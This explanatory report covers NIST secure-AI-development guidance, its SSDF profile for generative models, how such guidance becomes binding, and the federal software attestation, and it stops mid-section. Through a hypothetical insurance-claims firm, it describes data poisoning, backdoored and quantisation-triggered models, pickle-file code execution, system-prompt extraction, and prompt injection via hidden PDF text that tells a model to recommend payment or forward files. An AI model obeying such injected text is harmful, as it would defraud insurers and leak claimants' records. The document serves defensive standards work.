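# Government Standards for Secure AI Development: What a NIST-Led Standard Could Require and What It Would Cost Developers

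## What a secure development standard is and how NIST guidance becomes binding

A secure development standard is a published set of practices or requirements for building a system that resists theft, tampering and misuse. Software companies have worked with such standards for decades, and governments now want them for artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, does most of the drafting. NIST does not inspect companies, license models or issue fines. Companies still spend heavily to follow its documents because Congress, federal buyers and private customers can each make a voluntary document a condition of doing business. This compliance cost is what a developer spends to meet a requirement and prove that it has done so, including staff time and the cost of delay.

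On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), under which federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order covers only non-statutory documents, and agencies need not rewrite older ones. The legal definition of AI has not changed. NIST has renamed several projects. Its centre for testing advanced AI, formerly CAISI, appears as CAISSI in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and NIST (2026) calls the planned successor to its AI Risk Management Framework the SI Risk Management Framework. The text below keeps "AI", which is still the legal term.

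### One company's model, from design to retirement

The development lifecycle is the series of stages an AI system goes through: design, data collection, training, fine-tuning, testing, release, operation and retirement. Few companies carry out all of them. For example, a hypothetical but ordinary firm of forty people sells insurers a service for sorting claims. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model. The firm fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on old claims files and charges insurers for access, but it has never seen the original training data.

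*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025) is NIST's main account of what can go wrong. It is a taxonomy that sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

At the design stage, the claims firm picks a base model and decides whether to connect it to just the claims database or perhaps also to email or payments. The choice of connections limits the damage any later attack can do. Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating the model as untrusted and building the rest of the system on the assumption that the model will at some point produce malicious output.

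Data collection comes next, and most of it happened before the firm existed. Developers of large models gather text from all over the web. Some publishers of training datasets distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, so an attacker may be able to buy a domain on the list and replace the text of the old page. This is called data poisoning. A relatively small share of bad examples can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen word or phrase sets off. One partial defence takes little effort. The publisher posts a cryptographic hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and the downloader checks their copy against it. This catches pages swapped after the publisher computed the hash, but not poison that was already there, which is hard to find in a huge collection. The firm's fine-tuning data is also at risk of poisoning, because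 it consists of documents written by claimants, some of whom want claims like theirs to be approved.

An attacker can also publish a poisoned model and wait for people to download it and build on it. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and extra safety training, so the firm can't rely on its own training to remove them. Opening the model file is a separate risk, because some older storage formats, especially Python's "pickle", can run commands as soon as a program loads the file. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the model's numerical weights, which keeps out malicious code but doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights themselves. If the firm saves money by running a quantised copy, with the weights stored at lower precision, it also needs to check that copy, because researchers have built models that look harmless at full precision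 but become harmful when quantised.

During fine-tuning, the firm's own machines become a target. Anyone who can edit the training code, labels or data can change the product without direct access to it. Fine-tuning can also make a model stop refusing dangerous requests, by accident or on purpose. Neural networks memorise some of their training data, so the tuned weights may contain pieces of real people's claims.

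Testing helps less than a software engineer would expect. A test measures how the model responds on one day to the attacks the testers thought of. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current methods may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, money or luck could exploit.

Once the firm has released the service, an intruder or a disloyal employee can copy the weights like any other file. For a company that keeps its best model closed, this is about the worst thing that can happen, because the thief can run the model without any of the owner's limits and study it to design stronger attacks. The claims firm has less to lose because anyone can already download the base model, so the thief gains only the tuning and whatever customer data the weights hold. This difference is a good argument for tiering, or setting stricter requirements for larger developers or more dangerous systems. NIST's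 taxonomy mostly leaves such break-ins to conventional cybersecurity, so a developer who worked only from its list of AI attacks would overlook a large part of the job.

Once a model is in operation, an attacker needs only an account. A competitor can try to extract the model by sending many queries and studying the answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that this method cannot produce an exact copy and that even a functional equivalent in general requires a prohibitive amount of computation, though researchers have recovered parts of commercial language models, including one internal layer. The system prompt, a company's standing instructions to its model, is much easier to extract. For some pairings of model and dataset, a small fixed set of queries recovered over 60% of the prompts. Limits on the number of queries slow extraction, but a determined attacker with resources can get around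 them.

The more troubling attack on a claims service is prompt injection. Without logging in to the service, a claimant can hide invisible text in a PDF that instructs the model to recommend payment or forward other people's files to an outside address. Such attacks matter more as companies build agents, which are systems that let a model act through software tools. NIST's draft successor to the taxonomy, SP 2400-102, concentrates on these attacks. NIST (2026) released the draft on 9 November with a separate index of attacks on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December.

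It is less clear than it should be whether the firm, the insurer or the developer of the base model has to act after a successful attack. NIST held a workshop on this in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. The remaining work listed in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes updating its ordinary guidelines for responding to cyber incidents and dividing responsibilities more clearly between developers, deployers and users.

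At retirement, the firm has to delete old weights, backups and access keys, as with any software. Deletion is harder if one insurer leaves and wants its files out of the model. Removing their influence exactly requires retraining, either from scratch or from a version saved before the files went in. Cheaper methods adjust the weights to reduce the influence of the deleted records, but they offer weaker guarantees. A deletion rule that a database company can follow at almost no cost could therefore require a model developer to pay for another training run.

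### Why rules for ordinary software leave gaps

Much of the above is ordinary software security. The claims firm needs logins, patches, backups and locked-down servers whether or not it sells AI. Studies of real incidents, as Vassilev and colleagues summarise them, support examining the whole system, including networks and storage. A fair objection to writing AI-specific standards is therefore that existing ones cover most of what attackers do. Two properties of models weaken that objection.

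The first is that data acts as code. In older software, the closest equivalent to prompt injection is SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model, however, receives instructions and data through one channel. Developers can mark untrusted text, train the model to rank its sources, or filter inputs, but these measures only help somewhat, and none gives full protection. Training data acts as code in an even stronger sense, because it determines what the finished program does. A rule about who may change source code therefore leaves out much of what shapes the program's behavior.

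The second is that nobody can read weights line by line. A reviewer can inspect the code of suspect open-source software, but there is no comparable audit for billions of numbers, and researchers have described backdoors that are, in theory, undetectable. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions, whereas people adopt most machine learning defences because they have worked so far. According to one theoretical result, if a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there is a prompt that will trigger it.

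Therefore, if a standard required a model to be "free of backdoors" or "immune to injection", no developer could show that its model complied, and no assessor could confirm it. A developer can show where the data and the model came from, who had access, which tests it ran, and what the system can do if the model misbehaves. I expect any workable standard to consist mostly of such requirements about conduct and system design, with test results as supporting evidence.

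Engineers can get stronger assurance through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. The avionics industry uses it. Vassilev and colleagues note that its very high cost has mostly limited it to uses where regulation requires it, and researchers have yet to scale it to today's large models.

### Four kinds of document

People use "standard" for many kinds of text, and arguments about cost often go wrong because one side is thinking of a list of aims and the other of a laboratory test. The table separates four kinds. Its wording about the claims firm's weights is invented, but the NIST documents in the last column are real.

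| Kind of document | Possible wording for the firm's weights | NIST example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome framework: results to reach, with the method left open | Only authorised people and programs can reach the weights. | Cybersecurity Framework |
| Practice list: things to do | Keep the weights in a repository with restricted access, and review the access list. | Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) |
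| Control catalogue: specific safeguards, some with values to fill in | Require two-factor login for every account that can read the weights; review those accounts every 30 days. | SP 800-53 |
| Testable standard with conformity assessment: requirements plus a set way of showing that a product meets them | The module that encrypts the weights has passed an accredited laboratory's tests. | FIPS 140-3, for cryptographic modules |

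A control is a specific safeguard, such as restricting access or logging changes, that an assessor can check. Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that requirements are met, from self-declaration to outside audit. One of the least expensive forms is an attestation, a signed statement by a company that it follows stated practices. A government could ask for an attestation to an outcome framework, but it would gain little assurance, since a company can nearly always argue that it reached a loosely worded outcome. A company has much less room to argue about whether it carried out a specific task, such as a 30-day review.

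General documents need to be adapted for AI. NIST adapts a framework by writing a profile, which adds priorities and notes for one use or industry, and adapts its control catalogue by writing an overlay, which selects and adjusts controls for one kind of system. With these, the claims firm doesn't have to read more than a thousand catalogue entries to find the ones that matter to it.

Laboratory testing gives buyers the most confidence, but in its present form it is the least suited to AI. Vendors of cryptographic modules have often waited a year or more for a certificate, and changing a module can mean applying for another. Those vendors can tolerate the delay because encryption code changes slowly. A firm that retunes its model every few weeks would either be constantly waiting for certification or keep selling an old certified version with known weaknesses. It could more sensibly certify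 the parts that rarely change, such as the encryption or the access system, and cover the model itself with checks on how it works.

### NIST's task in AI

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and measurement is still its main work. Its AI mandate comes from 15 U.S.C. § 278h-1, which Congress enacted through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to Counsel Stack. PolicyRisk's *Standards for artificial intelligence* reproduces the full text. The law requires NIST to advance "collaborative frameworks, standards, guidelines" for AI and support technical standards for trustworthy systems. It also gave NIST two years from January 2021 to develop a voluntary risk management framework that does not require anyone to use particular products.

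Security is a rather small part of this. The framework has to define it as one aspect of trustworthiness, and NIST had to write best practices for the security of datasets about people. The Director *may* support most of the rest, including protection of training data, resistance to adversarial attacks and methods of auditing. In 2022 Congress added permission to set up testbeds for finding weaknesses in AI systems. The section authorises $64 million for this work in 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, and lists no amount for later years. These amounts are only ceilings, since Congress appropriates the money separately.

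The section gives NIST no power over a developer who ignores its advice. Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote that their NIST document creates no legal requirement and no defence under any law.

### How others make the text binding

Federal information security law is the oldest route. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, agencies must protect their systems in line with NIST's standards. The Secretary of Commerce approves some NIST texts as Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which agencies must follow. One of these, FIPS 200, requires agencies to choose their safeguards from the control catalogue SP 800-53. National security systems come under separate rules. The duty also covers systems that contractors run on an agency's behalf, so the claims firm's own systems would need these controls once it sorts disability claims for the Department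 of Veterans Affairs. If the firm delivers the work as a cloud service, it would normally also need authorisation through FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for such services, which draws on the same catalogue.

Procurement makes NIST guidance binding through contract clauses. The government needs no regulatory power over a seller, because it can decline to buy. The Defense Department has for years required contractors that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information to follow another NIST list, SP 800-171, and later added certification to check that they do. Other agencies for a time asked software suppliers to attest to practices from the SSDF. Contractors pass such clauses on to their subcontractors, so a small firm can be bound by NIST guidance without ever having dealt with the government. A false statement of compliance can also lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims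 Act, with triple damages. These clauses don't bind developers with no federal business, direct or indirect.

Legislatures can also name NIST's work in a statute. In the IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write security guidelines for agencies' internet-connected devices and barred agencies from buying devices that would keep them from complying. When a federal agency incorporates an outside document in a regulation, it can adopt only a stated edition, so the rule becomes outdated as attacks change. A law that also covers later editions stays current, but it lets NIST staff change a legal duty by revising a guideline. A smaller problem is that, after the 2026 renaming, a law or contract may cite a framework by a title its successor no longer uses. Dickey warns that "AI" and "SI" may not mean the same systems in every legal setting.

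A law can also cite a standard less strictly by creating a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a company from some liability if it follows the named standard. The company can still do something else and defend that choice in court without the protection.

Private contracts probably bind the most firms to NIST guidance, though nobody publishes a count. An insurer that buys the claims service will send a security questionnaire and may write a NIST framework into the agreement. A lapse is then a breach of contract, even if NIST's document calls the framework voluntary. The claims firm may well have ten such customers, each asking for slightly different evidence of the same practices. One accepted standard, even a strict one, would save the firm money on this work, and people who count only the cost of new rules can easily miss that saving.

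### The preference for voluntary consensus standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that wants to bind AI developers must therefore consider those standards before NIST's text. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and rules, sets out the details in Circular A-119, last revised in 2016. An agency that chooses a government-unique standard over an available consensus standard must explain why.

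The circular defines a consensus body as one whose process is open to interested parties, balanced so that no single interest dominates, and subject to due process and appeals. Decisions need general agreement but not unanimity. NIST's usual procedure is also open, with public drafts and comment periods like the current one for SP 2400-102, but NIST decides the final text without a vote. Under the circular's definition, a typical NIST guideline is therefore a government document, however many companies helped with it. Section 278h-1 supports this reading, since it directs NIST to take part in consensus standards work and to build such standards into its risk framework.

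The preference has mixed effects for developers. A consensus standard, particularly an international one, can serve in several countries, and industry engineers will have removed at least some impractical requirements. But large companies can afford to send people to years of committee meetings and the forty-person claims firm can't, so a process with "balance" on paper may still produce a text that suits big developers. Most standards bodies also charge for their documents, while NIST's are free. The bigger difficulty is how long consensus standards take to write. The exception for impractical cases lets an agency use a NIST text where no suitable consensus standard exists yet, which could be the usual situation for some years because attacks on AI agents are changing so fast.

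## NIST's secure software practices applied to AI models

NIST already had a list of practices for secure software when it turned to AI. It published the first Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) as a white paper in April 2020, drawing on guidance that software companies and industry groups had written for themselves. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, by Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, revised it in February 2022. The framework covers practices from writing a security policy to fixing flaws after release, and lets developers choose their own tools and methods.

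In July 2024, NIST published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), a profile that applies the SSDF to AI. The profile, also known as SP 800-218A, keeps the SSDF's tasks, rewording a few, and adds six new ones. It is for model producers, system producers and acquirers. Model producers develop generative models or large general-purpose models with dangerous uses. System producers build software on these models, and acquirers buy the result. All three need to use the profile together with the SSDF, because it doesn't repeat the SSDF's examples of how to carry out a task.

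### Forty-eight tasks and their ratings

The profile lists 48 tasks, each with an identifier such as PS.1.3 and a priority. High means the task is critically important to the security of model development compared with the other tasks. Medium means it directly supports that security, and low means it helps but is generally no more important than most others. NIST rated 21 tasks high, 22 medium and 5 low, so a small company can't use the ratings to decide much about what to postpone. Most tasks also have notes on AI, which may be recommendations (things an organisation should do), considerations (things it should think about doing) or plain information. Ten tasks have no such notes, which fits the view that much of AI security is ordinary software security.

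The SSDF sorts its tasks into four groups. One of them, "Prepare the organisation", covers policies, staff, tools and the computers developers work on. Most of its AI notes extend something a software company already has, such as job descriptions and security training, which should now cover model development and data science. Booth and colleagues also want companies to automate as much as they can, ideally leaving the vast majority of the work of securing model development to automated tools. The group's one new task, PO.5.3, is continuous monitoring of development environments, and it has high priority. A company should monitor every component that hosts a model, its weights or its training data, and its tools should raise an alert when activity passes a risk threshold. An older task about keeping environments separate (PO.5.1, also high priority) gains six recommendations. One is to give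 people and programs only the access to training pipelines that they need, and another is to scan continuously for passwords and keys left in plain text.

The profile makes more changes to "Protect the software", a group that covers code in the SSDF. Two new high-priority tasks extend it to data and weights. PS.1.2 covers protecting the data for training, testing and fine-tuning from unauthorised access and changes, and PS.1.3 does the same for weights. Developers should store weights apart from the data and check continuously that nobody has altered them or, if the model is closed, leaked them. Depending on the risk, suggested further safeguards range from encryption to air-gapped environments, meaning computers with no connection to outside networks. A recommendation under a third task, PS.1.1, allows only indirect access to weights, so an engineer could send requests to the model but couldn't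 copy the file. Booth and colleagues suggest that developers also consider preventing all human access.

The largest group, with 19 tasks, is "produce well-secured software". NIST added a new practice to it, PW.3, on checking data before use. Developers should look for signs of poisoning, bias and tampering (high priority), record where the data came from (medium), and include adversarial samples, which imitate an attacker's inputs, in training and testing (medium). The other big change is that testing now covers models. A company should scan all its models for malware and backdoors, test them for vulnerabilities, and test again whenever it retrains a model or adds a data source. These testing tasks have high priority. The backdoor scan is the weakest of them, because a clean result is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

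One rating in this group looks too low. The profile lists choosing a safe file format for models only as a consideration, under a low-priority task (PW.6.1). Yet switching away from formats that can carry malicious code, such as pickle, takes most developers almost no effort. The profile covers part of this risk under the high-priority task of verifying models that a company acquires from others.

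The last group, "respond to vulnerabilities", has no new tasks, and its main AI notes concern the cost of repair. A software company can often fix a flaw by changing a few lines of code, while a model developer may have to retrain the model. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend that companies account for the time and expense of rebuilding, and decide beforehand when they would stop using a model or return to an earlier version. They also note that old training data can help find the cause of a problem, but they list keeping it only as a consideration and give archiving each release low priority.

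### Ten tasks at the claims firm

Booth and colleagues took comments on a draft in the spring of 2024. The Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), an industry association with more than 200 members, suggested framing the text around an AI development lifecycle, because building a model involves different and additional steps. NIST kept the general software lifecycle for consistency with the SSDF and encouraged users to adapt it. As a result, a company looking for the tasks that apply to fine-tuning, for example, has to collect them from several groups of practices.

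The table does this for the claims firm, which is a system producer because it builds its service on someone else's model. The firm also does some of a model producer's work when it fine-tunes, which the profile covers. The insurers are acquirers. NIST doesn't assign individual tasks to any of these parties, so the last column shows one reasonable allocation, and the evidence listed is also only an example.

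| Stage | Task and priority | Evidence the firm keeps | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | PW.1.1: model the risks (high) | Dated threat model, with a reason for each connection the model has | Claims firm; insurers describe how they will use the service |
| Design | PW.4.4: verify acquired components (high) | Hash comparison, scan results and test report for the downloaded file | Claims firm; the base model's producer publishes the hash |
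| Data collection | PW.3.1: analyse data for poisoning and tampering (high) | Results of the checks and a list of removed files | Claims firm for claims files; the base model's producer for the original training data |
| Data collection | PW.3.2: track the origin of data (medium) | Register of datasets, with unknown origins marked | Each producer for its own data; insurers for files they supply |
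| Data collection | PS.1.2: protect data (high) | Access list, log of changes and a hash of each training set | Claims firm; insurers until they hand the files over |
| Fine-tuning | PO.5.3: monitor development environments (high) | Alerts, with notes on what staff did about each | Claims firm, with its cloud provider |
| Fine-tuning | PS.1.3: protect weights (high) | Access log, encryption settings and a hash of each version | Claims firm for the tuned weights |
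| Testing | PW.8.2: test and record results (high) | Test plan, results for each version and a list of open problems | Claims firm |
| Release | PS.3.2: collect and share provenance (medium) | List of components, including the base model's version | Each producer for its own parts; insurers ask for the list |
| Operation and retirement | RV.2.2: plan responses to risks (high) | Written criteria for stopping or rolling back, and a record of a rehearsal | Claims firm; insurers keep a manual fallback |

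At the design stage, Booth and colleagues supply a starting list of threats for the risk model, including poisoned training data, malicious content in inputs and theft of weights. The firm considers how each threat applies to its own product and might decide, for example, to give the model no access to email. The profile also suggests checking that the model doesn't make significant security decisions without a person involved. This doesn't cover business decisions such as paying a claim, so an insurer that wants a person to approve payments has to ask for that separately.

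The firm then checks the base model before using it, which is a high-priority task. It compares the file's hash with the published one, scans for malicious code and runs its own tests. The comparison works only if the company that produced the model published a hash or digital signature, which is a medium-priority task (PS.2.1).

The firm can search its own claims files for odd phrases that appear mostly in approved claims, and have someone read a sample. It also enters each dataset in a register, where the origin of the base model's original training data will probably be listed as "unknown", or something close to it. The profile allows this because an unknown origin can't be verified, but it recommends recording the gap. Disclosure by the base model's producer would help, but the profile lists this only as a consideration for the producer. The firm protects the files by limiting who can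 edit them, and computes a hash of each finished training set so that it can later show which data went into which version of the model.

During fine-tuning, the firm monitors the cloud account where it trains. Alerts for large downloads from the weights folder and for unscheduled training jobs would be useful. The firm stores the tuned weights apart from the claims files, and its engineers access the model through an internal service.

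PS.3.2 recommends that companies track which models they trained on sensitive data and decide whether to restrict those models to people who already have access to that data. This could be expensive. Suppose the firm has ten insurers as customers and tunes one model on claims from all of them. Staff at each insurer would then be using a model trained on the other nine insurers' files, which they have no right to see. If the firm follows the recommendation strictly, it needs ten separately tuned models, each with its own tests and archive. The profile also permits the firm to instead remove personal details before training, or test whether the model repeats them, and write down why it thinks this is enough.

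Testing is likely to be the largest regular cost, since the firm has to test again after every retraining. If it retunes a model every three weeks and each round of tests takes an engineer two days (both figures are invented), testing takes about 35 working days a year. A company of forty people would notice that but could manage it. With ten separate models and no automation, testing would take around 350 days, more than one full-time job. Booth and colleagues suggest automating tests where possible, and a firm with that many models would have little choice. The threat model and the written criteria for shutting down cost much less, because the firm mostly writes them once and then updates them.

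At release, the firm gives insurers a software bill of materials, a list of components that includes the base model and the libraries used in training. Some months later, a customer finds that hidden text in a PDF can change the model's recommendation. Staff use the firm's written criteria to decide whether to switch the feature off, go back to the previous version or carry on with extra checks. If the weakness is in the base model, the previous version probably has it too. The firm may then have to choose another base model and repeat most of the work in the table, while the insurers sort claims by hand.

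### Shared responsibility without a contract

Booth and colleagues expect model producers, system producers and acquirers to share responsibility in cases like this. An acquirer can make an agreement that specifies who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest that it has complied. This suits the claims firm and its insurers, which could add a table like the one above as an annex to their existing contract. The annex would also settle some disputes in advance, such as who is responsible for detecting poisoned documents in an insurer's own files.

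Allocating tasks by agreement works much less well between the firm and the producer of an open-weight model. The firm downloaded the model and accepted a licence, and the producer may not know that the firm exists. No agreement allocates the tasks for the original training, and the firm can't carry them out afterwards. It can only record what it doesn't know and limit what the model can do. A firm that rents a closed model does have a contract, but a company of forty people is unlikely to negotiate security terms with a large AI developer and will probably get the same standard documents as everyone else.

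M3AAWG raised this problem in its comments on the draft. It expected a large majority of organisations to be unable or unwilling to develop their own models, and called for more detail on managing AI supply chains, in the profile or in another document. It also asked whether NIST meant its recommendations for supply chains, for the resulting products or for both. On these points, the final text contains a short passage on sharing responsibility and a few recommendations about acquired models. NIST could have added a column showing which of the three parties would normally do each task. Thousands of companies would then not have had to work out the division separately, and parties with unusual arrangements could still have agreed on a different one.

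### What the profile leaves out

Like the SSDF, the profile excludes deployment and operation. This is a large omission for the claims firm, because prompt injection happens while the service is running. The profile does include some operational work. It recommends logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs, which a company mostly does in operation, and limiting direct access to models wherever they run. But other NIST documents cover work such as patching live servers and checking customers' accounts, so a company could carry out all 48 of the profile's tasks and still run its model on a badly protected server.

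The profile also covers only cybersecurity risk. It says organisations should manage other risks, such as privacy, intellectual property and bias, by other means, and it refers readers to other NIST publications. In practice these subjects overlap. If the claims firm logs every input, it creates a second collection of medical reports and home addresses, which thieves would want and privacy law may restrict. The profile has no advice on how long to keep such logs. It covers the security of training data but leaves out most other data management, such as deciding when to delete a dataset.

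Developers can track a model's source code with ordinary tools and return to any earlier version. The final weights, however, exist only after training and fine-tuning, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully track all the collection, processing and training that produced them. They recommend following secure practices "to the extent possible" for these stages and keeping a written record of whatever the practices don't cover. This record might be the most useful document for a buyer because it shows where to add other protections, but a supplier has an obvious reason to keep it short.

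Booth and colleagues don't distinguish code written by people from code written by AI, because they assume organisations should evaluate all source code before use. Sonar's *What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI* criticises this approach, arguing that the SSDF was meant for a world in which developers write the code, and that AI now produces more than people can review. Sonar wants NIST to mandate automated and independent verification. It sells code-checking tools, so it would gain from such a rule. The volume of code is a real problem, but the SSDF needs less rewriting than Sonar implies. It already lets companies choose between human review and automated analysis, and recommends automation throughout. However, it has no rule for when the same AI system writes the code and checks it. One of the 2026 bills would have NIST update the framework for AI-written code.

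### The revoked order and version 1.2

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told NIST to write the profile. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as MG+M's *Revocation of Executive Order 14110* (2025) records, but the profile survived. NIST had issued it under its general responsibilities in federal information security law, and companies had never been legally required to follow it, so the revocation did not relieve developers of any obligation. In January 2025 NIST (2025) still described the profile on its website as supporting the order. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page, last updated on 13 April 2026, does not include that description but still lists the profile as final.

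The profile still takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the revoked order. Broadly, this is a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. A contract can still use this definition because the order's text exists even though the order was revoked. The greater problem is that the profile is out of date, since it refers readers to the early 2024 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, which NIST replaced in March 2025. In 2024, Booth and colleagues were also considering adding a column of examples showing how to carry out each task. In April 2026, NIST was still listing the July 2024 text and knew of no SSDF profiles by anyone else.

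NIST has meanwhile been revising the parent framework, the SSDF. President Trump's cybersecurity order of June 2025, Executive Order 14306, kept the previous administration's instruction to update it, according to Jenner & Block's *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity*. The draft update, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), was published on 17 December 2025 and was open for comment until the end of January. *Secure Software Development Framework Update and DevSecOps Project* (Booth, 2026) gave 31 March 2026 as the target for the final version. Two weeks after that date, NIST's website still listed version 1.1 as final.

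The draft adds two practices. PO.6 is a plan for continuously improving security processes. PS.4 covers reliable updates, preferably with customers controlling when and how their software changes. The draft's list of changes includes nothing specific to AI, but PS.4 could matter a good deal to AI companies. An insurer may reasonably want to test a retuned model before relying on it. If each of ten insurers can postpone an update, the claims firm has to run several versions at once and keep them all secure, including old ones with known weaknesses. The AI profile has no notes or priorities for either practice because NIST wrote it for version 1.1.

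In the first SSDF, task PW.3.1 was to tell suppliers what security a company requires. NIST moved that task and retired its number in version 1.1, then reused the number in the AI profile for checking data for poisoning. A contract that cites "PW.3.1" should therefore name the document and its version.

### Does letting each company weigh the cost leave anything to enforce?

NIST addresses the burden on developers by letting them decide which of the profile's tasks to do. Booth and colleagues call the profile a starting point, "not a checklist", and expect organisations to adapt, customise and omit items. When choosing tasks and deciding how much time to spend on them, organisations should consider risk, cost, feasibility and whether the task applies to them. Companies may also need to update their cost models to account for the expense of developing AI. NIST provides no figures, so a small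 firm has to estimate the cost of each task itself.

This flexibility lets one document serve very different developers. The claims firm would waste its money if it kept its tuned model on air-gapped computers, but a company with a very dangerous model might be negligent if it didn't consider doing so. NIST also doesn't need to set a threshold between large and small developers or update it every year, and developers can replace old methods with new ones without a revision to the document.

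Almost any conduct is compatible with the profile. If the claims firm considers the risk of data poisoning and decides that checking for it costs too much, it has followed the profile as faithfully as a competitor that runs the checks every week. An assessor could ask to see the reasoning but would have no basis for rejecting it. In the draft of version 1.2 of the parent framework, Booth and colleagues also leave terms such as "qualified person" and "well-secured" for each organisation to define, and any frequency they give for a practice is only notional. The firm also doesn't bear all of the harm from its decision. If the tuned weights leak, the people whose medical details are in them suffer most, and they had no part in that decision.

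NIST wrote the profile as guidance, so it would be unfair to call its lack of precision a drafting failure. Customers can add that precision in their contracts. An insurer, for example, can require the firm to test every retuned model before release and send the results within five days. The tasks are also more definite than the objection implies, since anyone can check whether a company retested a model after retraining or whether an engineer can copy the weights. The main weakness is that the profile allows companies to skip tasks.

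A government that wanted an enforceable standard could therefore keep most of the text and narrow that permission. For example, it could require a developer either to carry out each of the 21 high-priority tasks or to give a written reason for leaving one out. The claims firm could explain in a paragraph why it doesn't need some costly safeguard, and an assessor could challenge a bad explanation. The rule would need to define a good reason, or companies would soon copy one another's explanations. Someone would also need to review the priority ratings, since NIST meant them as suggestions and a few, like the one for file formats, are doubtful.

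More detailed tasks would help too, and NIST has started on them. Kerman, Ogata and colleagues (2026) describe a project in which NIST and 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and IBM, show how to build the SSDF's practices into automated development systems using commercial products. In March 2026 they published details of a first example on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and they planned to break the SSDF's practices and tasks down into smaller, more actionable ones. A company could check many of those automatically, which would cut the cost of both the work and proving compliance. But "following the SSDF" could gradually come to mean buying the kinds of product that the participating companies sell. A small firm on a different cloud would then have to show that its cheaper arrangement is just as good.

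Federal suppliers already had a practical reason to ask what following the SSDF means, because the government had based a self-attestation form on the framework. A company that signs the form needs to know which tasks it may leave out without making a false statement. Friedman (2024), in *NIST sees opportunity to update secure software attestation common form*, reported that NIST's Kevin Stine thought the AI work might eventually lead to changes in the SSDF for procurement.

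## The federal software attestation, introduced and withdrawn

For about sixteen months, until January 2026, companies had to attest that they followed practices from the SSDF before federal agencies could use most of their software. This is the only time NIST's development practices have been a condition of selling to the whole federal government.

The requirement grew out of the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders slipped malicious code into a routine software update that many agencies then installed. On 12 May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which required NIST to publish guidance on secure development and OMB to make agencies follow it. *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), issued by OMB's director as memorandum M-22-18, required agencies to use only software whose producers could attest to practices that the government had picked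 from NIST's guidance. The duty fell on the agencies, so a supplier that refused to sign broke no law but could lose an agency's business.

Suppliers also needed a form to sign. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, had 120 days to write a common one and took eighteen months. On 9 June 2023, two days before the first deadline for collecting attestations, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023) postponed that deadline. Under the update, M-23-16, agencies had three months from the form's approval to collect attestations for critical software and six months for the rest. CISA and OMB released the form on 11 March 2024, and a week later suppliers could upload it to a central repository, according to CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024). The Department of Commerce (2024) required its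 staff to check every new technology purchase against the rule from 8 June, even purchases small enough to avoid most procurement paperwork.

### What a supplier signed

The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed the attestation. CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) contain the final text, in which the signatory attests that "to the best of my knowledge" the company consistently uses four sets of practices.

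| What the company attested to | Words that soften it | Related SSDF tasks |
|---|---|---|
| It builds software in secure environments, with separation, access logs, multi-factor login, encryption and monitoring | Encryption "to the extent practicable and based on risk" | 4 |
| It maintains trusted source code supply chains | "Good-faith effort" | 13 |
| It keeps records of where its own code and third-party components came from | "To the greatest extent feasible" | 10 |
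| It checks for vulnerabilities continuously and before each release, has a policy for dealing with them, and accepts reports from outsiders | "Automated tools or comparable processes" | 19 |

The mapping covers 31 of the SSDF's 42 tasks, some of them in more than one row. CISA included it only for reference, so a company attested to the four statements, not to the 31 tasks. The mapping omits PW.1.1, on modelling a product's risks, although NIST's AI profile gives that task high priority. A company could therefore sign truthfully without having written down who might attack its product and how.

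The signatory also promised to notify every agency that had received the form if the company stopped following the practices. Until the company gave that notice, the attestation also covered future versions of the product. A company could instead attach an assessment by an outside assessor approved under FedRAMP or by the agency, in which case nobody had to sign.

A wilfully false statement could be a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, the general law against lying to the federal government. A company that had been paid on the basis of a false form also risked liability under the False Claims Act.

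### Who did not have to sign

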